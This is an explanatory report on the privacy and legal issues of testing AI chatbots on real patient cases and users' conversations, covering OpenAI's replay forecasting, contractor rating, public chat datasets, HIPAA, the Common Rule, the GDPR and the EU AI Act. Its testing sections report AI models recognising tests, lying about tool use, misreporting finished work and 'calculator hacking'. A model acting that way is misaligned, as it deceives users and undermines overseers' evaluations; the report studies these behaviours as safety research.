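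PhysioNet, which distributes MIMIC-IV and other hospital datasets, has had to decide which of these arrangements are acceptable. Researchers who want its restricted datasets must sign an agreement not to share them with anyone else. In 2023, PhysioNet explained that this rules out pasting the records into ChatGPT or sending them to OpenAI's API. It pointed researchers to Amazon's Bedrock service, and to models hosted on Azure if they opted out of human review. The later *DischargeBench* sent MIMIC-IV records to OpenAI under zero retention, so researchers may now have more options. Anyone planning a test should check the current rules and the terms of each dataset.

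PhysioNet applied this restriction to MIMIC-IV, whose records were already de-identified. The clinic's 300 cases would probably be de identified less thoroughly, and its patients never agreed to share their records with researchers around the world. If the restriction is sensible for MIMIC-IV, the clinicians have at least as much reason to settle the provider's terms before they send the first case.

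## When do developers test models on their users' conversations?

Developers test models on users' conversations both before and after release. OpenAI replays old ChatGPT conversations through a new model to predict how often it will misbehave. OpenAI also pays contractors to rate answers to real users' prompts. Both practices draw on personal accounts, and the setting that permits them is on by default. A case a clinician types into a personal account can therefore become test material without the clinician or the patient hearing about it.

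### How a replay works

OpenAI calls its method Deployment Simulation. Suppose one of the twelve clinicians described Ingrid Solberg's case to ChatGPT in January 2026, on a personal account with the default settings. Before any test, OpenAI's software removes identifiers linked to the account and any other identifying details it recognises. OpenAI then draws a random sample of users' messages that includes the clinician's second question about Solberg. It keeps the conversation up to and including that question and discards the old model's answer and everything after it. An unreleased model then writes a new answer.

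Another model grades the new answer against a list of 20 unwanted behaviours. Some involve prohibited content, such as certain sexual material, and others involve dishonesty, such as lying about having used a tool. An automated audit also checks for misbehaviour that isn't on the list. OpenAI uses the share of answers that show a behaviour as its forecast of how often that behaviour will occur after release. Once the model is public, OpenAI grades a sample of its real answers in the same way and compares the result with the forecast.

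OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allowed the company to use their data to improve its models. It published only overall rates and comparisons. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the analysis excluded temporary chats, employees' chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. It also excluded conversations with attached files, but only because the software couldn't yet process them, so later replays could include scans and referral letters.

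OpenAI gave no error rate for removing identifiers when it announced the method. If the software missed an identifier in one conversation in a thousand, about 1,300 conversations would still contain one. Even if it removed every identifier, it would leave the ordinary details that made people traceable in the interview experiments.

The list of behaviours also limits what a clinic can learn from a replay. It covers self-harm, emotional reliance on the chatbot and made-up facts, but has no category for a missed diagnosis. A replay of Ingrid Solberg's case could catch a model's false claim to have searched the medical literature, yet pass an answer that overlooked Huntington's disease. OpenAI says the method could measure any property of a model's answers, so a developer could add medical errors if it had a reliable way to grade them.

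### How accurate the forecasts are

OpenAI's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurred 10 times in 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

Williams and colleagues compared replay with Challenging Prompts, a set of tests OpenAI already uses when deciding whether to release a model. They looked at behaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. In the categories both methods covered, Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance, compared with 92 per cent for replay.

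The Challenging Prompts also come from real users. OpenAI picked them because they had made earlier models misbehave, and uses them to test for disallowed content, so they may well include some of the more sensitive things people have typed. This use of customers' data predates Replay, which adds a random sample of ordinary conversations.

For GPT-5.4, the team also tried a simpler forecast, which assumed that each behaviour would remain as common as it had been with the previous model. This forecast did better than replay on the team's overall measure, although replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. Nine of the 20 rates had changed by a factor of less than 1.5, which favours a forecast of no change. Among the 11 that had changed more, replay was closer in eight. Replay seems most useful for warning developers that a behaviour's rate will change, which is when they most need a forecast.

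The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues think the main cause was that their replay software differed from the software that runs ChatGPT. They have since changed the replay software.

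The team's automated audit would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. But the team ran this check afterwards, on a fairly common fault they already knew about, so it is limited evidence that the audit would find an unfamiliar one. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were a stricter test because the team finalized them before looking at the real rates, though they included a change to the method made after GPT-5.4 came out.

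### Rare failures need more people's data

If a failure occurs in a share p of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n answers is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a rare failure occurs in a fraction p of conversations, a test on n conversations has a 95 per cent chance of including it when n is about 3/p. The clinic's 300 cases would therefore have a 95 per cent chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 100 cases. A replay of 100,000 conversations would have the same chance of revealing a fault that occurs three times in 100,000. A developer would need about 30 million conversations to have that chance with a failure that occurs once in ten million, and a replay of one million would have only about a one in ten chance of including it.

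OpenAI doesn't expect its current method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. It could look for rarer ones by replaying more traffic, but that would use more people's conversations. Red-teamers can write prompts to test for a rare danger without using anyone's data, but only if someone has thought of the danger. OpenAI describes replay as an addition to red-teaming, not a replacement for it.

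### Whether a model can recognise a test

Another weakness of conventional tests is that models often recognise them. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its results are poor evidence of how it will treat real users.

Williams and colleagues gave complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test or ordinary use. It labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones as tests. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of conventional tests correctly. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". When GPT-5.2 mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

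The team also used software to analyse the model's reasoning, the text it writes before it answers. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that someone was testing it in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of samples, depending on the type of test, compared with 0.018 per cent in real use. The rate in replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. When such reasoning appeared in the conventional tests, the software also more often classified it as having affected what the model did.

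These results support using realistic prompts more strongly than they support using private conversations. The conventional tests in the comparison included coding problems, mathematics questions and artificial scenarios, but no invented medical cases with the messy detail of real ones, so it's unclear whether GPT-5.2 would have recognised such a case as a test. OpenAI also notes that many of its conventional tests use real traffic and don't have this problem. For the twelve clinicians, a tidy case that ends in a textbook question may contain the same clues as an exam.

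### Replaying an agent takes more than the conversation

A chatbot's answer depends mostly on the text of the conversation, but an agent also opens files, runs programs and contacts other services. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the results of the agent's actions.

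They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had used Codex. A judge compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. When the simulating model had no extra material, the judge picked the simulated session 11.6 per cent of the time. The team then gave the model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of results from other sessions, and read-only access to online services. With these, the judge picked the simulated session 49.5 per cent of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing.

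The realism depended on keeping far more data. Williams and colleagues suggest that the same approach could work outside coding if the developer has the necessary files. For an agent used in a hospital, those files might be patients' charts, and the database would contain the results of searches about other patients. The privacy risk of replay is therefore likely to grow as more people use agents for sensitive work.

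### Public chats as a substitute

Researchers outside OpenAI can't see its private logs, so they need another source of realistic conversations. One option is WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they explicitly agreed to the release of their de-identified conversations.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 of these chats through five OpenAI models and compared the results with real failure rates, which only OpenAI can measure. The forecasts were usually of the right order of magnitude, and 95 per cent were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In a closely related analysis of three of the models by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared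 with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

This is better than one might expect from chats that are two or three years old. Two thirds of the sampled chats had no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted of a single greeting. People who have agreed to publication may also leave out their most sensitive concerns, a possibility Sheahan and Carroll recognised before they ran the test. This matters for medicine, where testers often want to study those concerns.

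Predictions based on WildChat were much less accurate for faults connected with agents, such as promising to work on a task in the background or misreporting what the model had finished. Errors for six such categories were about 37 times as large as for the others. Outside testers also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader modestly increased the average error for dishonest behaviours, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The increase was larger when the grader had to judge whether a model was concealing its uncertainty.

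Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. They sent 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four developers and used an OpenAI model to judge the answers. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic developed and that uses only invented conversations. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

If that agreement holds elsewhere, a tester who only wants to know which model is safer may not need real conversations. But both methods may simply give higher scores to models that are better in general, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge could favour OpenAI's models. The ranking also doesn't measure how often each model would fail in real use.

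The comparison produced 150,000 new answers, so a chat released in 2023 could end up in the logs of four companies. Sheahan and Carroll want developers to support newer public collections, made with users' consent and checked against private data. These would make outside tests more accurate but expose more than an internal replay does, because anyone can download a public chat. A developer could instead run an outside tester's grader on its private logs and return only the rates, but the tester would have to trust the developer to run it honestly.

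### Project Lily

People also read ChatGPT users' conversations to improve the model. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a programme in which OpenAI has hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's answers to real prompts. Cox saw instruction guides, internal messages and several of the prompts. The programme is separate from the checks OpenAI makes when it detects that a user may be planning to hurt someone.

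A contractor chooses a task from a dashboard and reads a real prompt, which can include the whole conversation. They summarise what the user seems to want, then rate and criticise a set of possible answers. The aims include making ChatGPT less flattering and stopping it from presenting itself as human. The ratings help to change the model as well as measure it, but the work resembles the grading that the twelve clinicians plan to do on answers about their patients.

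The dashboard doesn't show usernames, but it sometimes shows a "user memories summary" above the prompt, which describes what the person has used ChatGPT for and sometimes where they may live. This could reveal details that a clinician carefully left out of the prompt. If the prompt about Ingrid Solberg says only that she works at sea, the summary might add that the user is a doctor in a particular port.

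OpenAI told Cox that it runs conversations through a version of Privacy Filter before contractors see them, and acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. The filter's misses on unfamiliar notes suggest this is more than a remote possibility. Contractors are instructed to report any personal information they come across, but by then they have already read it.

To protect sources, Cox didn't quote any of the prompts, so readers can't judge how often they contain something sensitive. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote to itself, which suggests they didn't expect a human reader. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

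In *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't answer when 404 Media asked where it had told users about the contractors. After 404 Media published its story, OpenAI pointed to a help page. Constantin notes that where EU law applies, the company that collects people's data is responsible for informing them.

OpenAI now says in its help pages that it may send parts of users' content to outside companies for annotation (labelling and rating data). It also asks users not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want someone to review. This advice protects users who follow it, but a doctor who hasn't seen it may still enter a patient's information.

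On 16 September 2026, two days after Cox's report, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action, which needs a court's approval to proceed on behalf of a larger group. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent. The figure of millions comes from the plaintiffs; Cox reported the number of contractors but no total for the chats. OpenAI responded to the original story by pointing to its help page, and the lawsuit may well depend on whether such information, together with a setting that users can switch off, amounts to consent.

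### What the setting controls

The setting, "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Users can switch it off under "Data controls". The users who "allow" OpenAI to replay their conversations therefore include people who have never opened that menu. Even users who do open it might not guess from the setting's name that a contractor could read their chats.

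Switching the setting off affects only new conversations. If the clinicians finish their 300 cases in June and opt out in July, OpenAI may still use the June chats for training. It is unclear whether a later replay would leave those chats out. Deleting the chats may not help if OpenAI has already de-identified them.

Feedback is another exception. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can make the entire conversation available for training, even if the user has opted out.

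The clinicians have better options before they enter the first prompt. They could use a temporary chat, which OpenAI doesn't use to improve its models unless the user saves it, or a business plan or the API, where training is off by default.

Other companies also have people read some conversations. Anthropic confirmed that it uses human review and, according to Constantin, limits this to users who have turned on the relevant setting. It removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users that people review some of their saved chats, and it also removes account identifiers before outside reviewers read them.

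### Replay compared with human reading

Replay and human rating can use the same chats but expose people differently. In a replay, software can process every conversation, and OpenAI publishes only rates. In human rating, a contractor reads one person's words closely and may recognise a town, an employer or an unusual family. This risk is small for any single chat but increases with hundreds of readers and many conversations. Even a contractor who recognises nobody has read something the user may have thought was private.

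A replay will probably still require some human readers, because the developer can't know whether its rates are right unless someone checks a sample of the grader's decisions. The developer must also store the conversations until it uses them, and new answers can repeat identifying details that the software missed. Reporting only rates keeps those details out of the published results, but a breach or court order could still expose the conversations while they are in storage.

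Human raters can judge things that are hard to automate, such as whether an answer to a frightened person is kind or merely flattering, and a grading model may share the faults of the model it grades. But a developer could get many of these judgements without reading users' chats without their knowledge. It could pay contractors to write realistic prompts, or ask users to donate specific conversations. WildChat shows that some people will agree to share their chats, at least in return for free access. Donated chats would probably include fewer of the difficult personal conversations in which tone matters most, so the tests would be somewhat less realistic.

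Replay is easier to justify than having contractors rate users' chats. It needs fewer human readers, and OpenAI has published evidence of what it adds to safety testing, including where it failed. Cox's report describes what the contractors are trying to improve, but not how much their ratings improve ChatGPT or how much worse the ratings would be with donated chats. Showing raters the memory summary is especially hard to defend. They may need some of it to judge an answer tailored to the user, but the town where a doctor lives will rarely affect whether advice about a patient's jerking hands is good.

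## Which laws and review rules apply to a test?

The same 300 cases can fall under different rules depending on why someone runs the test. Suppose the clinic is considering three plans. In an internal quality check, the twelve clinicians test the chatbot to decide whether their colleagues may use it, and the results stay in the clinic. In a published study, they measure how often such chatbots give dangerous advice, so that other clinics can use the findings. In a vendor demonstration, a company that sells a chatbot asks for the cases to show what its product can do, and keeps the results for its sales material.

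### Is the test research on human subjects?

In the United States, the Common Rule governs federally funded or overseen research on people. An ethics committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve the research before it starts, unless an exemption applies. The rule applies only to an activity that counts as research and involves human subjects.

HHS's *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The definition includes testing and evaluation, so calling a project a test doesn't exempt it. A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator either gets information through interaction or intervention, or obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information. The rule's example of private information is a medical record, which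 is identifiable if the investigator knows, or can readily find out, whose it is.

Ingrid Solberg could therefore be a human subject, but her father couldn't, because he is dead. Her brother could arguably be one, since her case also contains private information about him.

The clinicians' internal check of the chatbot probably doesn't count as research. HHS advises that collecting patient data for clinical or administrative purposes isn't research, and gives the example of hospitals that search charts to see whether a new procedure has reduced prescription errors. That procedure had already been shown to work, whereas the clinicians don't know whether the chatbot is safe. HHS warns that a project may be research if staff try an untested intervention on patients and collect evidence about its effects. But the clinicians are using past cases, so no patient's care depends on the chatbot's answers.

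According to HHS, deciding to publish the results wouldn't by itself turn the check into research, and a project can be research even if nobody means to publish it. Whether a project is research depends on what it is designed to find out. Some institutions don't let the people running the project make this judgement. University Hospitals' *Quality Improvement FAQs for Clinical Researchers* (2019) tells staff in Cleveland to send every quality-improvement project to the IRB, even when they are confident it isn't research.

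The published study is research, because the clinicians want results that hold beyond their own clinic. Whether it involves human subjects is harder to settle. HHS says analysing existing data doesn't involve human subjects if the investigators can't readily identify anyone in it. But these investigators treated the patients. Ingrid Solberg's doctor would recognise her case without her name, so she is still identifiable to at least one of them. The clinic could have a colleague outside the study choose the cases and remove identifying details, then give them to investigators who have never met the patients.

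Iris Jenkins, who directs research integrity at Virginia Tech, suggested that IRBs probably don't consistently treat projects in which investigators de-identify private records and feed them to an AI tool. The investigators might argue that their study is about the tool and not about any person. Jenkins spoke at a workshop held by OHRP, the federal office that oversees the Common Rule, and recorded in *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024).

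The meaning of "readily" identifiable may also change. An AI agent that can trace an interview to its speaker for less than a dollar makes more people identifiable than manual searches of a telephone directory did. The Common Rule requires federal agencies to re-examine what counts as identifiable at least every four years, and to consider whether new techniques produce identifiable information. A red-team exercise that tries to identify the people in anonymous transcripts could itself count as research with human subjects, since the definition covers identifiable information that an investigator generates.

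Testers can also be human subjects if the study collects information about them through interaction, such as by comparing how the twelve clinicians phrase their questions or interviewing them about the errors they missed. Kevin McKee, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the OHRP workshop that IRBs review surprisingly few of the AI research projects that involve participants.

A vendor demonstration usually isn't research, because the vendor wants to sell its product. But the Common Rule notes that some demonstration programmes include research activities. If the vendor uses the cases to measure error rates and presents the figures as evidence about medical chatbots in general, calling the project a demonstration won't keep it outside the rule's definition of research.

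### The exemption for existing records

Even research on human subjects can be exempt from full review if it only reuses information that someone collected for another purpose. SACHRP's *Recommendations on the Interpretation and Application of §_.104(d)(4) the “HIPAA Exemption”* sets out the grounds (SACHRP is a committee that advises HHS on research protections). Three of them could matter to a test:

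- The information is publicly available.
- The investigator records it in a way that doesn't readily reveal who the subjects are, doesn't contact them and won't re-identify them.
- The investigator uses identifiable health information in a way that HIPAA already regulates.

A tester who downloads a public collection of chats might be exempt from review because the chats are publicly available, even if one describes someone who never agreed to its release. Jenkins pointed out that it isn't always clear what "publicly available" covers. The second ground for exemption would not cover a test meant to re-identify people.

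The third ground probably doesn't cover a clinic's test on a hosted chatbot. Under HIPAA, "use" means use inside the organisation that holds the data, and sending the data to anyone outside is a "disclosure". Federal officials told SACHRP that they had deliberately limited the exemption to uses so that data wouldn't pass to organisations that HIPAA doesn't bind. SACHRP recommends extending it to two hospitals that work together, because HIPAA binds both, but doesn't recommend the same for a technology company. The case for an exemption is stronger if the chatbot's provider has signed a HIPAA contract, because the provider then has duties under the law, but the clinic would still be wise to get a ruling from an IRB. The clinic can avoid the problem by running a model on its own machines.

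If no exemption applies, the IRB can still waive the patients' consent. HHS lists the main conditions: the risk must be minimal, the waiver must not harm the patients' rights or welfare, and the research must be impracticable without the waiver. Where appropriate, investigators must also give patients relevant information afterwards.

### Why many company tests fall outside the rule

The Common Rule applies to a project only if a federal department conducts, funds or otherwise regulates it, or if the institution has agreed with the government to apply the rule to such projects. A company that pays for its own test usually meets none of these conditions.

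OpenAI, for example, replayed 1.3 million conversations to test a general method and published the results, which looks like research as the rule defines it. But if no federal body funded or regulated the work, the rule didn't require an IRB to review it, however many people the conversations described. A university team with a federal grant to analyse 300 of the same chats might have to apply for approval.

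Many company tests wouldn't meet the Common Rule's definitions anyway. A developer who checks one product before release may not be seeking generalisable knowledge, and one who removes account details may conclude that the chats no longer identify anyone. Jenkins observed that many AI projects don't fit the definition of human subjects research, and that many of those that do are exempt. Such projects can still harm people, as Jessica Vitak of the University of Maryland, who moderated an earlier panel at the workshop, noted, so the Common Rule is a poor guide to which tests are risky.

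### When HIPAA lets a clinic use patient data

HIPAA applies to nearly all American healthcare providers, because it covers any that send bills electronically. It doesn't restrict records that meet its de-identification standard. To use other patient records, the clinic needs a purpose that HIPAA permits, and that purpose is different for each version of the test.

The internal check can count as "health care operations", a category that includes assessing and improving the quality of care and doesn't require the patients' permission. The category excludes studies whose primary purpose is generalisable knowledge, so it doesn't cover the published study. The clinicians also have to limit the data to the minimum the check requires. For example, the chatbot needs Ingrid Solberg's symptoms to answer the question, but not her record number.

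Even for a permitted purpose, the clinic must have a contract with any outside company that handles identifiable patient data for its operations (a "business associate") before sending it anything. The contract has to limit what the provider does with the data, and require it to protect the data and report breaches. When the contract ends, the provider must return or destroy the data if that is feasible. Ordinary personal accounts don't normally come with such a contract, so the clinicians could have a lawful reason for the check and still break the law by running it on one. Zero data retention doesn't replace the contract, because the provider still receives the data.

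For the published study, HIPAA's usual route is a written authorisation from each patient. An IRB or a privacy board, which reviews only the privacy side of research, can waive this requirement. SACHRP lists the criteria:

- The use poses no more than a minimal risk to privacy. The investigators need a plan to protect the identifiers, a plan to destroy them as early as possible, and written assurances that no one will reuse the data improperly.
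- They couldn't practicably do the research without the waiver.
- They couldn't practicably do it without the patient data.

The choice of account and the design of the test affect whether investigators can meet each of the waiver criteria. Investigators will find it harder to promise early destruction if the provider may keep a flagged prompt for two years, and hard to promise that no one will reuse the data if the account allows training. They can't meet the last criterion if invented cases would answer the question. The waiver must also cover sending the data to the provider, and the clinic must be able to tell patients about that disclosure if they ask where their records went.

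A limited data set falls between identifiable and de-identified records. The clinic removes names, record numbers and most other direct identifiers. According to d3rx's *HIPAA Research Uses and Disclosures (45 CFR 164.512(i))*, the clinic may keep dates, cities and ZIP codes, and may share the result for research, public health or health care operations. The recipient must sign a data use agreement (Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues, 2025, *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy*).

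The agreement matters because the data can still identify a person. A limited data set could include Ingrid Solberg's age, her visit date and the name of the port, as well as her occupation, which isn't on the list of details to remove. The recipient therefore has to promise not to identify or contact the patients. A university partner may readily agree to this, but a chatbot provider's standard terms are unlikely to include such a promise.

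The vendor demonstration is the hardest version to justify under HIPAA. If the clinic asks the company to run the test to help the clinic decide whether to buy, the company is arguably working for the clinic, and a business associate contract could cover it. Sales material serves the company, so the clinic would need each patient's authorisation or properly de-identified cases. The clinic also generally can't accept payment or another benefit, such as a discount, for identifiable records without the patients' authorisation.

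### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies to personal data whether or not the project is research, so a clinic in the EU has to comply in all three versions. Hallaj and colleagues explain that it also applies to organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour.

Every use of personal data needs a legal basis, which can be consent, a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, or the organisation's legitimate interests. A public hospital might rely on its public task, and a private clinic on its legitimate interest in checking a tool before staff use it.

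Health data needs a further justification. Article 9 bans the use of health data, genetic data and several other special categories unless an exception applies. The United Kingdom's version, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, now specifies that data used under an exception still needs an ordinary legal basis. The exceptions include explicit consent, the management of health services by people with a duty of confidentiality, and scientific research with legal safeguards. The internal check might fit the health-services exception, and the study might fit the research one, though national laws differ in what they add. Neither obviously fits a vendor's sales material. The vendor's commercial interest could at most provide the ordinary legal basis, so the vendor would probably also need explicit consent, or would have to use anonymous cases.

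A 2026 draft from the Council of the European Union would restate in the GDPR that reusing data for scientific research is compatible with the original purpose of collecting it. That would help the published study more than the other two versions, but it wouldn't remove the need for an Article 9 exception.

The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the controller, and one that handles the data on the controller's behalf is a processor. In the internal check, the clinic is the controller. The provider can be its processor if a contract limits the provider to the clinic's instructions. If the provider also uses the prompts to improve its own models, it becomes a controller for that purpose and needs its own legal basis. The clinic would then have disclosed patients' data to another controller, which is much harder to justify than hiring a processor.

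A controller must also carry out an impact assessment before it starts anything likely to pose a high risk to people. The GDPR gives large-scale use of health data as an example, though three hundred cases may not be large scale. European regulators also treat sensitive data, vulnerable people such as patients, and new technology as signs of high risk. They generally expect an assessment when two or more are present, as they are in all three versions. The clinic would use the assessment to describe the data's path, explain why invented cases won't work, and say how it will reduce the risks. It would need most of this for a waiver in the United States as well.

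### Pseudonymised data after EDPS v SRB

If the clinic sends the provider Ingrid Solberg's case as "Patient 17" and keeps the list linking the number to her name, has the provider received personal data? The EU's highest court addressed a similar question in September 2025, in a case about a failed bank.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments on possible compensation. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to Deloitte, which was valuing the effects of the bank's collapse. Some respondents complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them. A lower court then annulled the EDPS's decision.

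In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union overturned the lower court's ruling and held that pseudonymised data isn't personal data for everyone in every case. If the codes and other measures prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the duty to inform people depends on the controller's position when it collects the data. The Single Resolution Board could identify the commenters at that point, so it had to tell them about Deloitte, the recipient, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

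The court sent the case back to the lower court for a final decision. The court was applying the privacy regulation for EU institutions, not the GDPR, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the two laws define personal data identically. Hallaj and colleagues, like many earlier accounts, always treat pseudonymised data as personal data. That is still correct for the clinic, which holds the list, but no longer for every recipient.

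The first part of the ruling may help the clinic less than it seems. Deloitte received comments with the names replaced, but the provider would receive a case about the only harbour pilot in a small port. Because the provider runs models that can search the web, it could identify her without the list, so the case would probably still be personal data when the provider holds it. A vaguer case about a woman with a physical job might not be personal data for the provider.

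Pseudonymising patient cases doesn't remove a clinic's duty to tell patients who will receive their data. A privacy notice that mentions only treatment and billing won't cover a test on an outside chatbot. If the clinic decides on the test after it has collected the data, the GDPR generally requires it to inform patients before using their data for the new purpose.

Constantin applies the ruling to the contractors who read ChatGPT conversations and concludes that OpenAI's duty began when it collected the chats, whether or not the contractors could identify the users. This is convincing for the people who typed the chats, but it doesn't settle the position of a patient whose doctor typed in the case, because the SRB dispute concerned people who had written the comments themselves. The GDPR has a separate duty to inform people whose data comes from someone else, with an exception when contacting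 them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A provider with no names or addresses could well rely on that exception, and then only the clinic could tell Ingrid Solberg.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the act's rules on testing. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026.

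Testing whether a model treats ethnic groups differently may require data about ethnicity, which Article 9 of the GDPR protects. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The omnibus replaced that provision, Article 10(5), with Article 4a, which extends the permission to other AI systems and models and to deployers, the organisations that use AI in their work. The clinic where the twelve clinicians work would be a deployer.

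The permission is narrow. In January 2026, as National Law Review reports, the EU's data protection bodies urged lawmakers to allow such uses only where "strictly necessary", and the final text has those words. The tester must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job.
- The tester limits reuse and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
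- Only authorised people can see the data, and the tester documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The tester deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The tester records why it needed this data and why other data wouldn't do.

These conditions would rule out most bias tests that use real cases on a hosted chatbot. Sending the cases to the provider appears to break the ban on access by other parties, although the article doesn't say whether a processor working under the clinic's instructions counts. The first condition is also a problem, because testers can look for racial bias with invented patients who differ only in race or name. Article 4a covers only bias, so a clinic testing whether a chatbot misses tumours needs another justification.

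The article already applies, but the omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including the duty to check for bias. Those duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as some biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows the amended text, confirms that the act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Before the omnibus, Article 60 let providers of Annex III systems run real-world tests outside a regulator's supervised programme. Providers can now also test AI in many regulated products this way, including medical devices, but other laws on testing those products still apply. Article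 60 requires a testing plan and, in most cases, participants' informed consent.

None of the three versions is likely to need an Article 60 plan, because the clinicians are replaying past cases and no patient receives care based on the answers. Article 60 would apply if a developer of a high-risk diagnostic tool tried it on patients in the waiting room before putting it on the market. The GDPR governs the patients' data in either case.

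Since 2 December 2026, the act has also banned the use of AI to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The omnibus's preamble accepts red-teaming for child sexual abuse material where national law provides a defence, but it mentions no such allowance for intimate images. A tester checking whether a model will undress someone in a photograph should therefore use an invented face or a person who has explicitly consented.

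### NIST's guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Under the 2023 version, evaluations involving human subjects should meet applicable requirements, including those that protect the subjects, and represent the relevant population. A 2024 companion for generative AI suggests letting people withdraw consent to the use of their data. It also recommends anonymisation, differential privacy and similar techniques to make it harder to link a model's output to a person.

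NIST's guidance creates no legal duty, and its first recommendation refers testers back to the Common Rule and HIPAA. It is more useful to a company that the Common Rule doesn't cover but that wants a standard to follow. Its two aims, protecting people and testing a representative group, can also conflict. A representative test of the clinic's patients would include rare and recognisable cases like Ingrid Solberg's, which are the hardest to protect.

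The table sets out what each version would require if the cases could still identify patients and the chatbot ran on a provider's computers.

| | Internal quality check | Published study | Vendor demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research under the Common Rule? | Probably not | Yes, but the rule binds only work with a federal link | Usually not |
| Ethics committee | Only if the clinic's policy requires a ruling | Review or an exemption, if the rule applies | Not normally |
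| HIPAA route | Health care operations | Patients' authorisation, a waiver, or a limited data set | Operations if the vendor works for the clinic; otherwise authorisation |
| US agreement with the company | Business associate contract | Terms that match the authorisation or waiver; a data use agreement for a limited data set | Business associate contract if the vendor works for the clinic |
| GDPR legal basis | Public task or legitimate interests | Public task, legitimate interests or consent | Consent, or possibly legitimate interests |
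| GDPR exception for health data | Management of health services | Scientific research or explicit consent | Probably explicit consent |
| GDPR role of the company | Processor, if it only follows the clinic's instructions | Processor, on the same condition | Controller for its own sales material |
| GDPR impact assessment | Advisable, and probably required | Advisable, and probably required | Advisable, and probably required |
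| Telling patients under the GDPR | Yes, before the test | Yes, with some exceptions for research | Yes, before the clinic shares the cases |
| AI Act testing plan | No | No | No, if it uses only past cases |

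## Can consent make the use of a real case acceptable?

HIPAA may let the clinic run its internal check without Ingrid Solberg's consent, and an ethics committee might do the same for the published study. She could still object to either. If the clinic does ask her, her agreement does little to justify using her case unless she understands the test and feels free to refuse. Her agreement also covers only her, although the case describes her brother too.

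### What each person would need to know

Ingrid Solberg would learn almost nothing about this test from a general form that lets the clinic use records "for quality and research". The American Psychological Association's checklist for psychologists choosing an AI tool, *Evaluation of an AI-Enabled Clinical or Administrative Tool* (2024), is a better starting point. It covers how long and where the company keeps data, whether it shares the data or trains models on it, and whether a user can delete it, all of which patients would also want to know.

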